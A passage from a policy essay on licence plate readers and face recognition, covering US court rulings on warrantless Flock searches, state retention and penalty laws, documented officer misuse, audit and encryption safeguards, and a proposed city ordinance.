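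The Institute for Justice (2025), the law firm representing the residents, argued that the gaps did not matter because officers could infer habits from the sightings they had. This argument is stronger for routines than for single trips. Two photographs a day may be enough to show that someone drives to work at eight and comes home at six, but they will often miss a single visit to a clinic.

### Kyle and the Alabama ruling

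In May 2026, Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed a car with California plates. He entered the plate in Flock's national database and found more than 50 sightings in several states from the previous month. He stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

According to *Reason*, Alaniz entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the query before he had seen a violation. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Alaniz had already watched Kyle change lanes without signalling. In either account, he had nothing close to probable cause for drug trafficking.

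On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill ruled that the query was an unconstitutional search and excluded the drugs. She called plate readers "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance", as quoted in Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). She acknowledged that they reveal less than phone records, but was troubled that the police could catalogue everyone's whereabouts over an extended period and use the information later for any purpose. In response to the argument about public roads, she pointed out that phones travel on them too.

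In late November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama refused to follow Hill's Oklahoma ruling. The defendant, whom prosecutors accuse of taking a minor across state lines for sex, had cited it in asking him to exclude plate-reader evidence. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. He described the readers as giving a "snapshot" of a car on a public road, and only if the driver passes a camera. Hill had warned that the network might grow until it missed nothing, but Lewis replied that courts must rule on the technology as it is.

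### Where the judges disagree

The judges agree that one photograph of a number plate is not a search and that a complete record of someone's movements would be protected. They disagree about a searchable record that covers nearly every driver but has large gaps and shows only public roads. For Hill, it is enough for protection that the police can look back at anyone's movements over a long period. Lewis and the Norfolk judge think the record must come much closer to continuous tracking.

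The number of sightings does not explain the difference.

| Case | Records | Average sightings per day | Period examined | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* | Phone masts | 101 | 7 days | Yes |
| *Chatrie* | Google location data | 720 | 2 hours | Yes |
| Norfolk | Plate readers | 2 to 3 | 21 days | No |
| Kyle | Plate readers | Just under 2 | A month | Yes |

Kyle's car appeared slightly less often than the Norfolk residents' cars. However, her sightings covered several states and an officer had looked her up, whereas Norfolk's police had never looked up either plaintiff outside the lawsuit. But Hill would probably have ruled for the Norfolk residents if an officer had searched their records for a whole month.

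Lewis has the better reading of *Chatrie* itself, because Kagan repeatedly noted that phones reveal what people do indoors. That does not fully settle the question in the Fourth Circuit, though, because the Baltimore planes never filmed indoors either. The Norfolk appeal therefore depends more on the gaps between cameras, which is a weaker ground for the city because those gaps shrink when a police force buys more cameras or connects to someone else's.

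Hill's objection to tracking over an extended period has its own problem, because *Chatrie* rejected the idea that any period is short enough to escape the Fourth Amendment. Kagan warned that officers could get around a six-hour limit by requesting data for the morning and then for the afternoon. It is likewise hard to explain why a month of plate records would be protected but a single day's would not.

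In a lecture published by Stanford Law School as *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), the Stanford law professor Orin Kerr argues that judges have only two coherent choices. They can treat every query of a plate-reader network as a search, or they can treat none as searches while the cars are on public roads. Most people would prefer a rule in between, but one based on the number of cameras in a town would let the police stay just under the limit. A rule based on combining sightings would require judges to decide when ordinary detective work, which has always involved connecting facts, became a search.

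In *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called this question close and difficult. It compared earlier cases, in which police queries had returned anything from two images to 2,500 results. The court warned that the technology before it was a leap beyond most of those cases, but it still let prosecutors use the evidence.

Kerr's point is a good reason for legislatures, rather than courts, to set the limit. A judge who allowed 21 days of records but not 22 would need a constitutional reason for the difference, while a legislature can just choose a number.

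### The position in December 2026

Most courts still let the police query plate readers without a warrant. Hill's ruling does not bind other judges, and Flock expects a higher court to overturn it. The day after her ruling, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit claiming that San Jose's network violated the state constitution, an outcome Reason describes as more typical. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, the law professor Tokson (2026) sees recent cases as a sign that the readers are unconstitutional. The Alabama ruling came two weeks after he published his article, so it is too early to call this a trend.

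Appeals courts will have more influence. The Norfolk case is before the Fourth Circuit. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, heard argument on Flock cameras in the autumn, according to Kerr. A federal appeals court in Chicago has a case about Illinois's plate readers (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*). Defendants are also raising the issue in state courts, including a man connected to five armed robberies who filed an appeal in Texas in October (Jones and Freemon, 2026, *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*). If the federal appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court will be more likely to take a case about cameras.

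### Why the cameras stay up

Hill excluded evidence from one prosecution but did not order anyone to take down a camera or delete a photograph. The Baltimore ruling was also about officers looking at images the city had already collected. Even if every court adopted Hill's view, police could keep photographing all passing cars and would need a warrant only to look through the records.

According to people suing San Jose, public employees across California searched the city's license plate records nearly 2.5 million times in the second half of 2025. Courts could not issue that many warrants, so a warrant requirement would still force officers to give up most of these searches.

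A warrant requirement for queries might not affect live alerts. Norfolk's system notifies officers when a camera detects a plate on a watchlist, but the judge in the Norfolk case treated this function as largely irrelevant. An alert shows where one listed car is at one moment, which is close to Lewis's snapshot.

The Norfolk residents are asking for more than Hill granted. They object to the collection and storage of the photographs and want an injunction. The judge allowed them to bring that claim, although he thought they could not challenge queries that nobody had made about them. If they win on appeal, courts could limit the network itself, including how long the city keeps its records.

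### Buying the data instead

After *Carpenter*, police began buying location data from brokers instead of asking judges for warrants, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn't Enough*. These agencies argue that they have not searched anybody, because a company willingly sold them data it owns.

The Court in *Chatrie* did not decide whether they are right. Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location records, and a buyer does not demand anything. But she also wrote that the search took place when the police gained access to the data, which a purchase also gives them. Her reasons for protecting the records would apply equally to a sale, since Chatrie had not agreed to let Google either sell records of his movements or surrender them. A court could therefore extend the ruling to purchases, but agencies have no reason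 to stop buying until one does.

Amodei wants Congress to close the "bulk collection / data broker loophole". He accepts that the loophole is older than AI but argues that AI makes the purchased data far more revealing. The proposal is one item in a list of policy ideas, and he does not say how a statute should define bulk analysis. Anthropic published detailed proposals alongside his essay, but they cover testing AI models and job losses, not this loophole. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill against government purchases of such data, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate did not pass it.

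To cover cameras, a statute would need wider wording than Amodei's description, which refers to data that Americans "share with private companies", such as internet providers. A driver shares nothing with a company whose camera photographs her car. Firms that help lenders repossess cars collect plate sightings on public streets and sell access to them. A statute should cover records that companies collect about people as well as records that people provide. It should also cover footage that a company gives away, because agencies could otherwise get the same data without buying it.

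### Privately owned cameras and live recognition

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and anyone acting on its behalf. A shop that films its own car park is not conducting a search, and it can usually offer the recording to the police.

Norfolk's police can search their own 176 Flock cameras and 43 that belong to other owners. These private cameras make up about a fifth of the network, and the police considered their locations when deciding where to put new cameras. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not an argument* claims that Flock acts as the government's agent when a city hires it to run cameras, so whatever the company collects counts as collected by the government. That is plausible for cameras a city pays for, but much harder to apply to a homeowners' association that bought a camera for its own reasons and later agreed to share the footage.

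Courts could avoid this problem by examining the database query instead of the camera. Hill treated the deputy's use of Flock's database as a search, and that reasoning would apply no matter who owned the cameras that photographed Kyle's car.

None of these rulings covers live face recognition. Its defenders could cite *Carpenter*'s exception for ordinary security cameras and argue that an alert reveals only one moment in a public place. Opponents could reply that an ordinary security camera does not measure every passer-by's face.

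Retrospective face searches are closer to *Chatrie*. Kagan worried that police could draw a boundary around a rally and learn who had attended. An officer who ran face recognition on footage of the rally would learn the same thing. The footage would still come from a public street, so judges who agree with Lewis would probably not consider running face recognition on it a search.

### State laws on plate readers

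Some states have set numerical limits, which judges find hard to justify. Since July 2025, Virginia has required police to delete most plate records after 21 days and allowed them to share the records only with other agencies in the state. Norfolk had previously kept them for 30 days. The limit does not apply to data that officers have downloaded from Flock's system, which is a large gap if downloading is easy.

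The table shows how far the rules and penalties vary between four states, as their legislatures enacted them.

| State | How long police may keep ordinary records | Consequences of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Maine (2009) | 21 days | Criminal penalty |
| Arkansas (2013) | 150 days | The person harmed can sue for at least $1,000 |
| California (2015) | No general limit | The person harmed can sue for at least $2,500 |
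| Virginia (2025) | 21 days | Criminal penalty for deliberate misuse |

New Hampshire is far stricter. Its law requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matches one they are looking for. They can still find a stolen car as it passes, but they cannot look up where anyone drove last week. The law is probably the best American example of a rule that keeps a technology's accepted use and removes most of its capacity for mass surveillance. However, it also prevents detectives from searching later for a car that nobody knew to look for at the time of the crime.

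The right to sue is useful because excluding evidence helps only people whom the state prosecutes. If an officer looks up a former partner's car, there is no trial and no evidence to exclude. California's minimum payment gives the former partner a reason to sue even if she cannot prove a financial loss. It also makes large claims possible. The *Javorsky vs Flock complaint* (2026), a class action, invokes the 2015 statute. If 100,000 drivers each won the minimum, Flock would owe $250 million, although they would first have to show that a violation had harmed them.

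State judges can also exclude evidence under state law, even if the Fourth Amendment permits it. A district judge in McClain County, Oklahoma, refused to accept plate-reader evidence two years before the Kyle ruling, as KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024) reports. He relied on state privacy statutes and a 2016 law meant to reduce the number of uninsured drivers.

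These laws do not always prevent the sharing they prohibit. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* reports that federal immigration officers gained informal access to camera networks despite state laws against it. Some campaigners now want plate readers banned. The ACLU published a model bill to regulate them in February 2026, but in September its senior policy counsel told a Senate subcommittee that a ban would protect privacy best. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders have since introduced a federal bill to ban the readers, according to TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional*.

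### State laws on faces

Illinois passed the best-known biometric law in 2008. A company must get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face, and must delete the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one payment for repeated scans by the same company, because damages for every scan could have bankrupted employers.

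Texas also requires companies to get consent, but only its attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion in 2024 over its use of face recognition on photographs. Few individuals could have brought a case of that size, but residents have to depend on one elected official to enforce the law.

Neither statute does much to restrain the police. Illinois exempts state and local agencies and contractors working for them, and the Texas law covers commercial uses. A Chicago shop that compares customers with a watchlist therefore risks a lawsuit under the Illinois law, but the police can use a camera outside its door to do the same without that risk.

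A few states regulate police face recognition directly. Washington State's law of 2020 forbids public agencies to use it to identify people in real time or track them persistently unless they have a warrant, face an emergency, or have a court order to look for a missing person. Maine prohibited most government use of face recognition in 2021, with an exception for serious crimes, and made evidence from unlawful searches inadmissible. In 2023 Montana banned continuous face surveillance by public agencies and began requiring a warrant for many police searches. Most states have no comparable rule on live recognition, so a police force there can start using it without a judge's approval unless its city council objects.

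## What makes a deployment rule enforceable

A rule on who may search a camera network protects people only if someone can find out when an officer breaks it and then stop that officer. American licence plate readers provide the best available evidence on whether this happens, because the software logs each search, and residents and reporters have obtained many of the logs through public records requests.

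### Officers who tracked people they knew

The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. In 26 of these cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. By late September the newspaper's count had reached at least 100 police employees, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026). The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) listed 279 incidents by October, but that total includes stops police made because a camera misread a plate.

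The table shows how some of the cases came to light. Several are still only accusations. In Menasha, Wisconsin, for example, the officer has pleaded not guilty to misconduct over five searches (The Marshall Project, 2026).

| Who ran the searches | Number | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Police chief, Braselton, Georgia | About 600 | He told his ex-girlfriend, who later found the full number on a public website |
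| Officer, Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 | The victims checked the same website |
| Officer, Menasha, Wisconsin | 5 | His ex-girlfriend complained |
| Officer, Indianapolis, Indiana | 3,759 | Reporters analysed public information |
| Deputy, Pinellas County, Florida | 300 | Reporters noticed a pattern in the logs |
| Officer, Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 | The police audited their searches |
| Five officers, Albany, Georgia | Not published | Flock's software flagged their searches |

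The website Have I Been Flocked collects search logs that governments have released. Futurism reports that victims themselves uncovered most of the first 14 stalking cases the Institute for Justice found. Internal audits uncovered more cases after the publicity of summer 2026. Indianapolis police had not regularly audited their searches until then, and their first audit of the whole system helped lead to charges against five officers.

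David Ulevitch, a partner at an investment firm that backs Flock, calls the number of cases "infinitesimally small". Flock has 140,000 active users, so 100 offenders would be about one in 1,400. But that counts only those who were caught, and departments that check their logs often find several at once. DeKalb County, Georgia, suspended eight officers in August 2026.

### Purpose limits and the reasons officers type

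A purpose limit lets a police force punish an officer who searches for an ex-girlfriend, because the officer can't claim the rules allowed it. The limit works badly if nobody can tell what a search was for. In Norfolk, officers gave the reason as "cj", "stolen" or "inv" in nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. Campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, found that 85% of searches there had a one-word reason and less than 3% had a link to a criminal case.

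Flock introduced a drop-down menu of search reasons in late 2025. Many officers now choose "other", according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026). A menu can also make a bad search look legitimate. The Menasha officer had labelled his searches "welfare" checks, but according to an affidavit he wanted to know whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic.

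Requiring a case number would help more, because an auditor can check the search against the case file. An officer could still enter the number of an unrelated case, but that would be a specific lie that someone could check. Flock lets agencies make case numbers compulsory but does not require them to.

Searches for immigration enforcement show how purpose limits fail when agencies share data. 404 Media obtained the search logs of Danville, Illinois, through a records request and found that officers from across the country had entered reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. ICE had no contract with Flock and got the data by asking local police. In Kettering, Ohio, where the police chief had promised that nobody would use the cameras for immigration enforcement, users ran 184 such searches in January 2026. Authorities outside California ran more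 than 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's records, some of them for immigration enforcement, which state law forbids.

Reporters could find the Danville searches only because officers had given an honest reason. Flock later built a filter that excludes Illinois cameras when the stated reason indicates a purpose Illinois prohibits. An officer who knows that typing "immigration" triggers the filter can avoid it by leaving the word out. ACLU of Maine objects that vague entries get past the filter, and points to an Oregon police department that entered "investigation" 111 times in one month.

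A city can avoid much of this by refusing other agencies direct access. About 75% of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, according to the ACLU of Oregon. Some cities do not know who has access. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request showed that hundreds of outside agencies had access without permission, and the city shut its cameras down.

### Approval, watchlists and retention

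Prior authorisation makes an officer persuade someone else before searching. Approval by a supervisor would stop many searches made for personal reasons, but not those by the person in charge. The Braselton offender was the police chief, and in Creve Coeur, Illinois, the chief allegedly told other officers to track his ex-wife.

A judge is a better check on a police chief. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who now advises agencies and vendors, objects to requiring warrants because officers usually need plate information quickly and waiting could delay the response to a threat. That is a good argument for letting police search first in an emergency and seek approval afterwards, as the EU does for live face recognition, but a weak one for exempting searches of last month's records. Judges also rely on what officers tell them, so someone still has to check later that the application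 was true.

Watchlist criteria limit whom the cameras look for. They fail if a single officer can add a name, as a Florida deputy allegedly did with an actress he then raced to pull over. They can also fail when a force imports another agency's list. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that agencies commonly connect their readers to lists from an FBI database, one of which targets immigrants on behalf of ICE. Police in Sparks, Nevada, received alerts from that list although their own policy prohibited using the system for immigration enforcement. Entries can also be outdated or mistaken, so each one needs an expiry date.

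Retention limits stop officers from searching far into the past, but they do little against an officer who keeps checking. The Indianapolis officer in the table averaged 12 searches a day, so a single day's records would have been enough to follow his wife. Equipment faults can also cause data to be kept past the limit. In Bangor, Maine, readers made by the company Leonardo kept data beyond the state's 21-day limit, and its technicians could not fix the problem. A legislature that sets a retention limit should therefore also require someone to check that expired data have been deleted.

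### Logs, audits and telling people

An access log deters misuse and supplies evidence, but it does not stop a search, and it can record one under the wrong person's account. One Indianapolis officer said he had used a colleague's account that was still logged in on his laptop. Investigators found more than 1,000 searches for his ex-wife. In Akron, Ohio, an officer could still search the network while on leave after a fatal shooting. A system should log people out automatically and close their accounts when they go on leave.

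Logs have become less useful to outsiders. On 11 December 2025 Flock removed officers' names and searched plates from the logs that agencies receive about each other's searches, according to a police reply in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. The reply gave officer safety and active investigations as the reasons. The concern has some basis, since 404 Media's *Flock Leaked Cops’ License Plate Searches via DuckDuckGo, Bing* reports that search reasons and some plates had appeared in public search engines. But a woman can no longer use those logs to learn that an officer in another town looked her up. It would be better to give an independent auditor the complete log and publish a version without plates.

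Thirteen states require police departments to audit plate-reader searches, but the quality of an audit depends on the people who run it. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged a detective with misusing Flock after he had helped investigate another officer for the same thing. The number of searches also makes auditing difficult. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* estimates that a town sharing its data nationally would have to review about 150,000 searches a week. At one minute each, that would occupy more than 60 full-time staff.

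Telling people that police have searched for them would uncover misuse that an auditor misses, because a woman would know if the officer who searched for her was her ex-boyfriend. No authority notified the Braselton chief's victim. She bought a device to find hidden cameras and took her car to a mechanic three times to look for a tracker before the chief told her that he had used Flock. Even then, he admitted to only one search. When she asked for a restraining order, a judge refused because she could not prove continuing abuse.

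Police can't notify a suspect during an investigation, but they can do so later. American wiretap law already generally requires notice within 90 days of the end of the order, unless a judge postpones it. Notice of a search for a car is harder to give safely because it would go to the registered owner. If a wife has fled in a car registered to her violent husband, a letter saying that police had looked for it could put her in danger. Someone would have to check for such cases before sending a notice.

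### Penalties and the off switch

Excluding evidence, as the Oklahoma judge did in the Kyle case, deters searches meant to produce a conviction but does not deter stalking. Criminal penalties apply to more offenders but vary widely. At least eight states have made plate-reader misuse a crime. Idaho has not, and its attorney general did not prosecute a sheriff who had searched for his wife's car hundreds of times. A former California deputy got six years in prison for offences that included stalking and misuse of data. A Florida officer who had tracked his girlfriend got probation and a $618 fine. Prosecutors in Florida's Pinellas County dropped charges against a deputy relating to 381 searches, according to Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026).

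If officers keep breaking the rules, a city needs to be able to switch the system off. Several cities have had trouble doing this, though it should be the simplest safeguard. Plymouth, Minnesota, cancelled its contract with Flock after the cameras wrongly flagged the motoring journalist Joel Feder. Flock did not respond to the notice, so the police chief had staff unplug the cameras. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) reports that a month later Flock still would not say when it would remove them. TechSpot reports that Flock reinstalled some cameras that a California city had removed.

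A camera's physical state doesn't show whether it is collecting data. Kristianto (2026), in *Surprise residents question why Flock cameras remain up more than a month*, found many devices still in place after the city of Surprise, Arizona, had ended its contract, though they may not have been collecting data. Police in Excelsior Springs, Missouri, disclosed that cameras covered with bags had still captured drivers' data. Cities should therefore check that records have stopped arriving. Alexandria, Virginia, scheduled such a check for November, although its own police were to carry it out, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026).

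### Who checks the police in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's requirement that an inspector approve each use of recognition is stricter than the practice of many American departments, where an officer just types in a plate. It would probably stop a constable from using the system to look for an ex-girlfriend. The 180-day limit on recognition data is also clear, though much longer than the limits in Maine and Virginia.

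But both are the police force's own rules. The inspector belongs to the force that wants the search, and the force can extend the 180 days by changing its policy. Press coverage of the launch does not mention a judge who approves searches or an outside auditor who reads the logs. Hong Kong has a privacy commissioner and a general privacy law, but the law exempts the police from some requirements when they are investigating crime. Residents also can't complain about a search they don't know about.

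The difference matters most for searches that senior officials want. Because national security is one of the network's stated purposes, an inspector who approved a search for a government critic might be following the rules. In the United States, people outside the police exposed many of the abuses in the table, using records that the police had to release. Internal approval can't replace this outside scrutiny. Britain has proposed an outside watchdog for face recognition but has not yet created it.

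### Limits built into the cameras

Some limits work without anyone noticing a violation. A camera can itself compare each plate with a watchlist, send an alert if there is a match and immediately delete everything else. Officers then have no past records to search. They could still add someone to the watchlist for personal reasons, and the city would need an engineer to confirm that the camera deletes the data.

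Encryption allows a city to keep records without letting officers browse them. The camera can replace each plate number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. Someone with the key can compute the code for one car and find its records, while the others remain unreadable. Without a secret key, a computer could work out the plates by trying all of the roughly 78 billion combinations of seven letters and digits. If the key changes daily, following a car for a month takes 30 keys, and a judge who allows three days of tracking needs to release only three. The photographs need encrypting too, or officers could read the plates in them.

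Encryption also prevents the vendor from reading the records if someone else holds the keys. *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, published by the activist-run site Have I Been Flocked, found that an account named "Flock Intelligence" had searched the cameras of Dunwoody, Georgia, 606 times in five months. The site could not identify the account's operator, but a city should know who is searching its records.

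A query cap blocks further searches for the same plate after a set number. The cap should apply to the plate rather than the account, so that an officer cannot evade it by borrowing a colleague's login. A cap of five a month would have stopped almost all of the Indianapolis officer's 3,759 searches. A cap would not have stopped the Menasha officer, whose five alleged searches included one of the most intrusive in the record.

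### Using AI to check the searches

Barak argues on the blog Windows on Theory that AI can scale oversight as well as surveillance. A program could check every plate-reader search for repeated plates and off-duty activity, and compare the stated reason with the case file. If it flagged 1% of the 150,000 weekly searches (an invented rate), people would have 1,500 to examine. At ten minutes each, this would take about six full-time staff instead of more than 60.

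Flock's "audit assistance" feature, launched in April 2026, is a simple automated auditor, and it found the suspicious searches in Albany. But only about one in four agencies has turned it on, and it sends its alerts to police supervisors. In Braselton, the chief could have ignored them, so an automated auditor needs to report to someone the police do not control.

Barak also describes a limit of his own suggestion. An AI agent ordered to audit a taxpayer might not detect that officials had chosen the person for political reasons. Similarly, a program could confirm that a search matched an open case without detecting that the police had opened the case to harass a critic. It would be much better at catching stalkers than at catching politically motivated investigations whose paperwork was in order.

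### A rule for one city

A city that wanted plate readers could combine these safeguards in an ordinance:

1. Cameras compare every plate with a watchlist. The city keeps other records for seven days, encrypted with a key that changes daily. Police hold the keys for today and yesterday, and an independent city auditor holds the rest.
2. The watchlist may contain only stolen cars, cars linked to missing people in danger, and cars linked to suspects in listed serious crimes. Each entry needs a case number and expires after 14 days unless an officer renews it. Officers must compare the photograph with the listed plate before stopping anyone.
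3. To look up one car in the records of the last two days, an officer needs a case number and approval from a supervisor in another unit. Police may do this five times a month for any one plate. Further or older searches need a warrant.
4. A search for every car near a place always needs a warrant. It may cover at most 30 minutes, and only for a killing, a serious injury or a kidnapping.
5. Other agencies may not search the system. They can ask the city's police, who must apply the same rules.
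6. If someone's life is in danger, police can search first and must apply for a warrant within 24 hours.
7. The auditor receives every log entry immediately, notifies the car's owner within 90 days unless this would be dangerous or a judge postpones it, and can suspend an account or the whole system.
8. The city may disconnect the cameras at any time, and the vendor pays for each day it is late in removing them.

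A state legislature would have to add any rule on excluding evidence, since a city cannot tell courts what to admit.

Suppose a resident reports a stolen car. An officer adds it to the watchlist, and a camera spots it the next morning. The officer checks the photograph because cameras can misread plates. In Toledo, Ohio, police held an innocent driver at gunpoint after a camera read a 7 as a 2. A supervisor can also approve a search of the past two days to see where the thief went. The ordinance allows these steps with very little delay. If an officer had falsely listed his ex-wife's car as stolen, the auditor's software would find an entry with no theft report.

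A detective then asks for a month of one driver's movements because he suspects her of carrying drugs. The system cannot supply them because it keeps only seven days of records. A judge can release those seven days and authorise a watch on the car from then on, but only if the detective has probable cause rather than a hunch. The drawback of such a short limit is that when someone finds a body three weeks after a murder, detectives will not be able to check which cars passed the house. A city could keep records for 21 days instead, but it would then have a much more revealing record to protect.

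Finally, suppose an officer asks for every car near a protest where somebody broke a shop window. The ordinance does not allow this, because property damage is not one of the listed crimes. Officers make such requests in practice. EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* (2025) found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Maass, also of EFF, explains that the logs covered 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies, and that the protest searches were identifiable because officers had stated the connection.

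A bill that Washington State lawmakers debated in 2026 would explicitly protect protests from licence plate readers, according to Live Science's *AI systems are enabling mass surveillance in the US*. An officer could evade a rule like that by entering "vandalism" as the reason for a search. The city's ordinance restricts all searches by location, which software can check regardless of the reason the officer gives.

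If someone had shot a protester, a judge could approve a search of the camera records. Four cameras that each recorded ten cars a minute would produce 800 records in 20 minutes, nearly all about people who had nothing to do with the shooting. The judge could order police to view only the records of cars that matched a witness's description and to delete the rest. An officer might try to avoid the warrant by writing down plates at the protest and looking them up one at a time. But each lookup would need a case number and a supervisor's approval, and dozens of lookups in one afternoon would alert the auditor.

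The ordinance would not bind neighboring towns or federal agents using their own cameras. A federal court could also order the city to hand over any records it still held, but not those it had already deleted.
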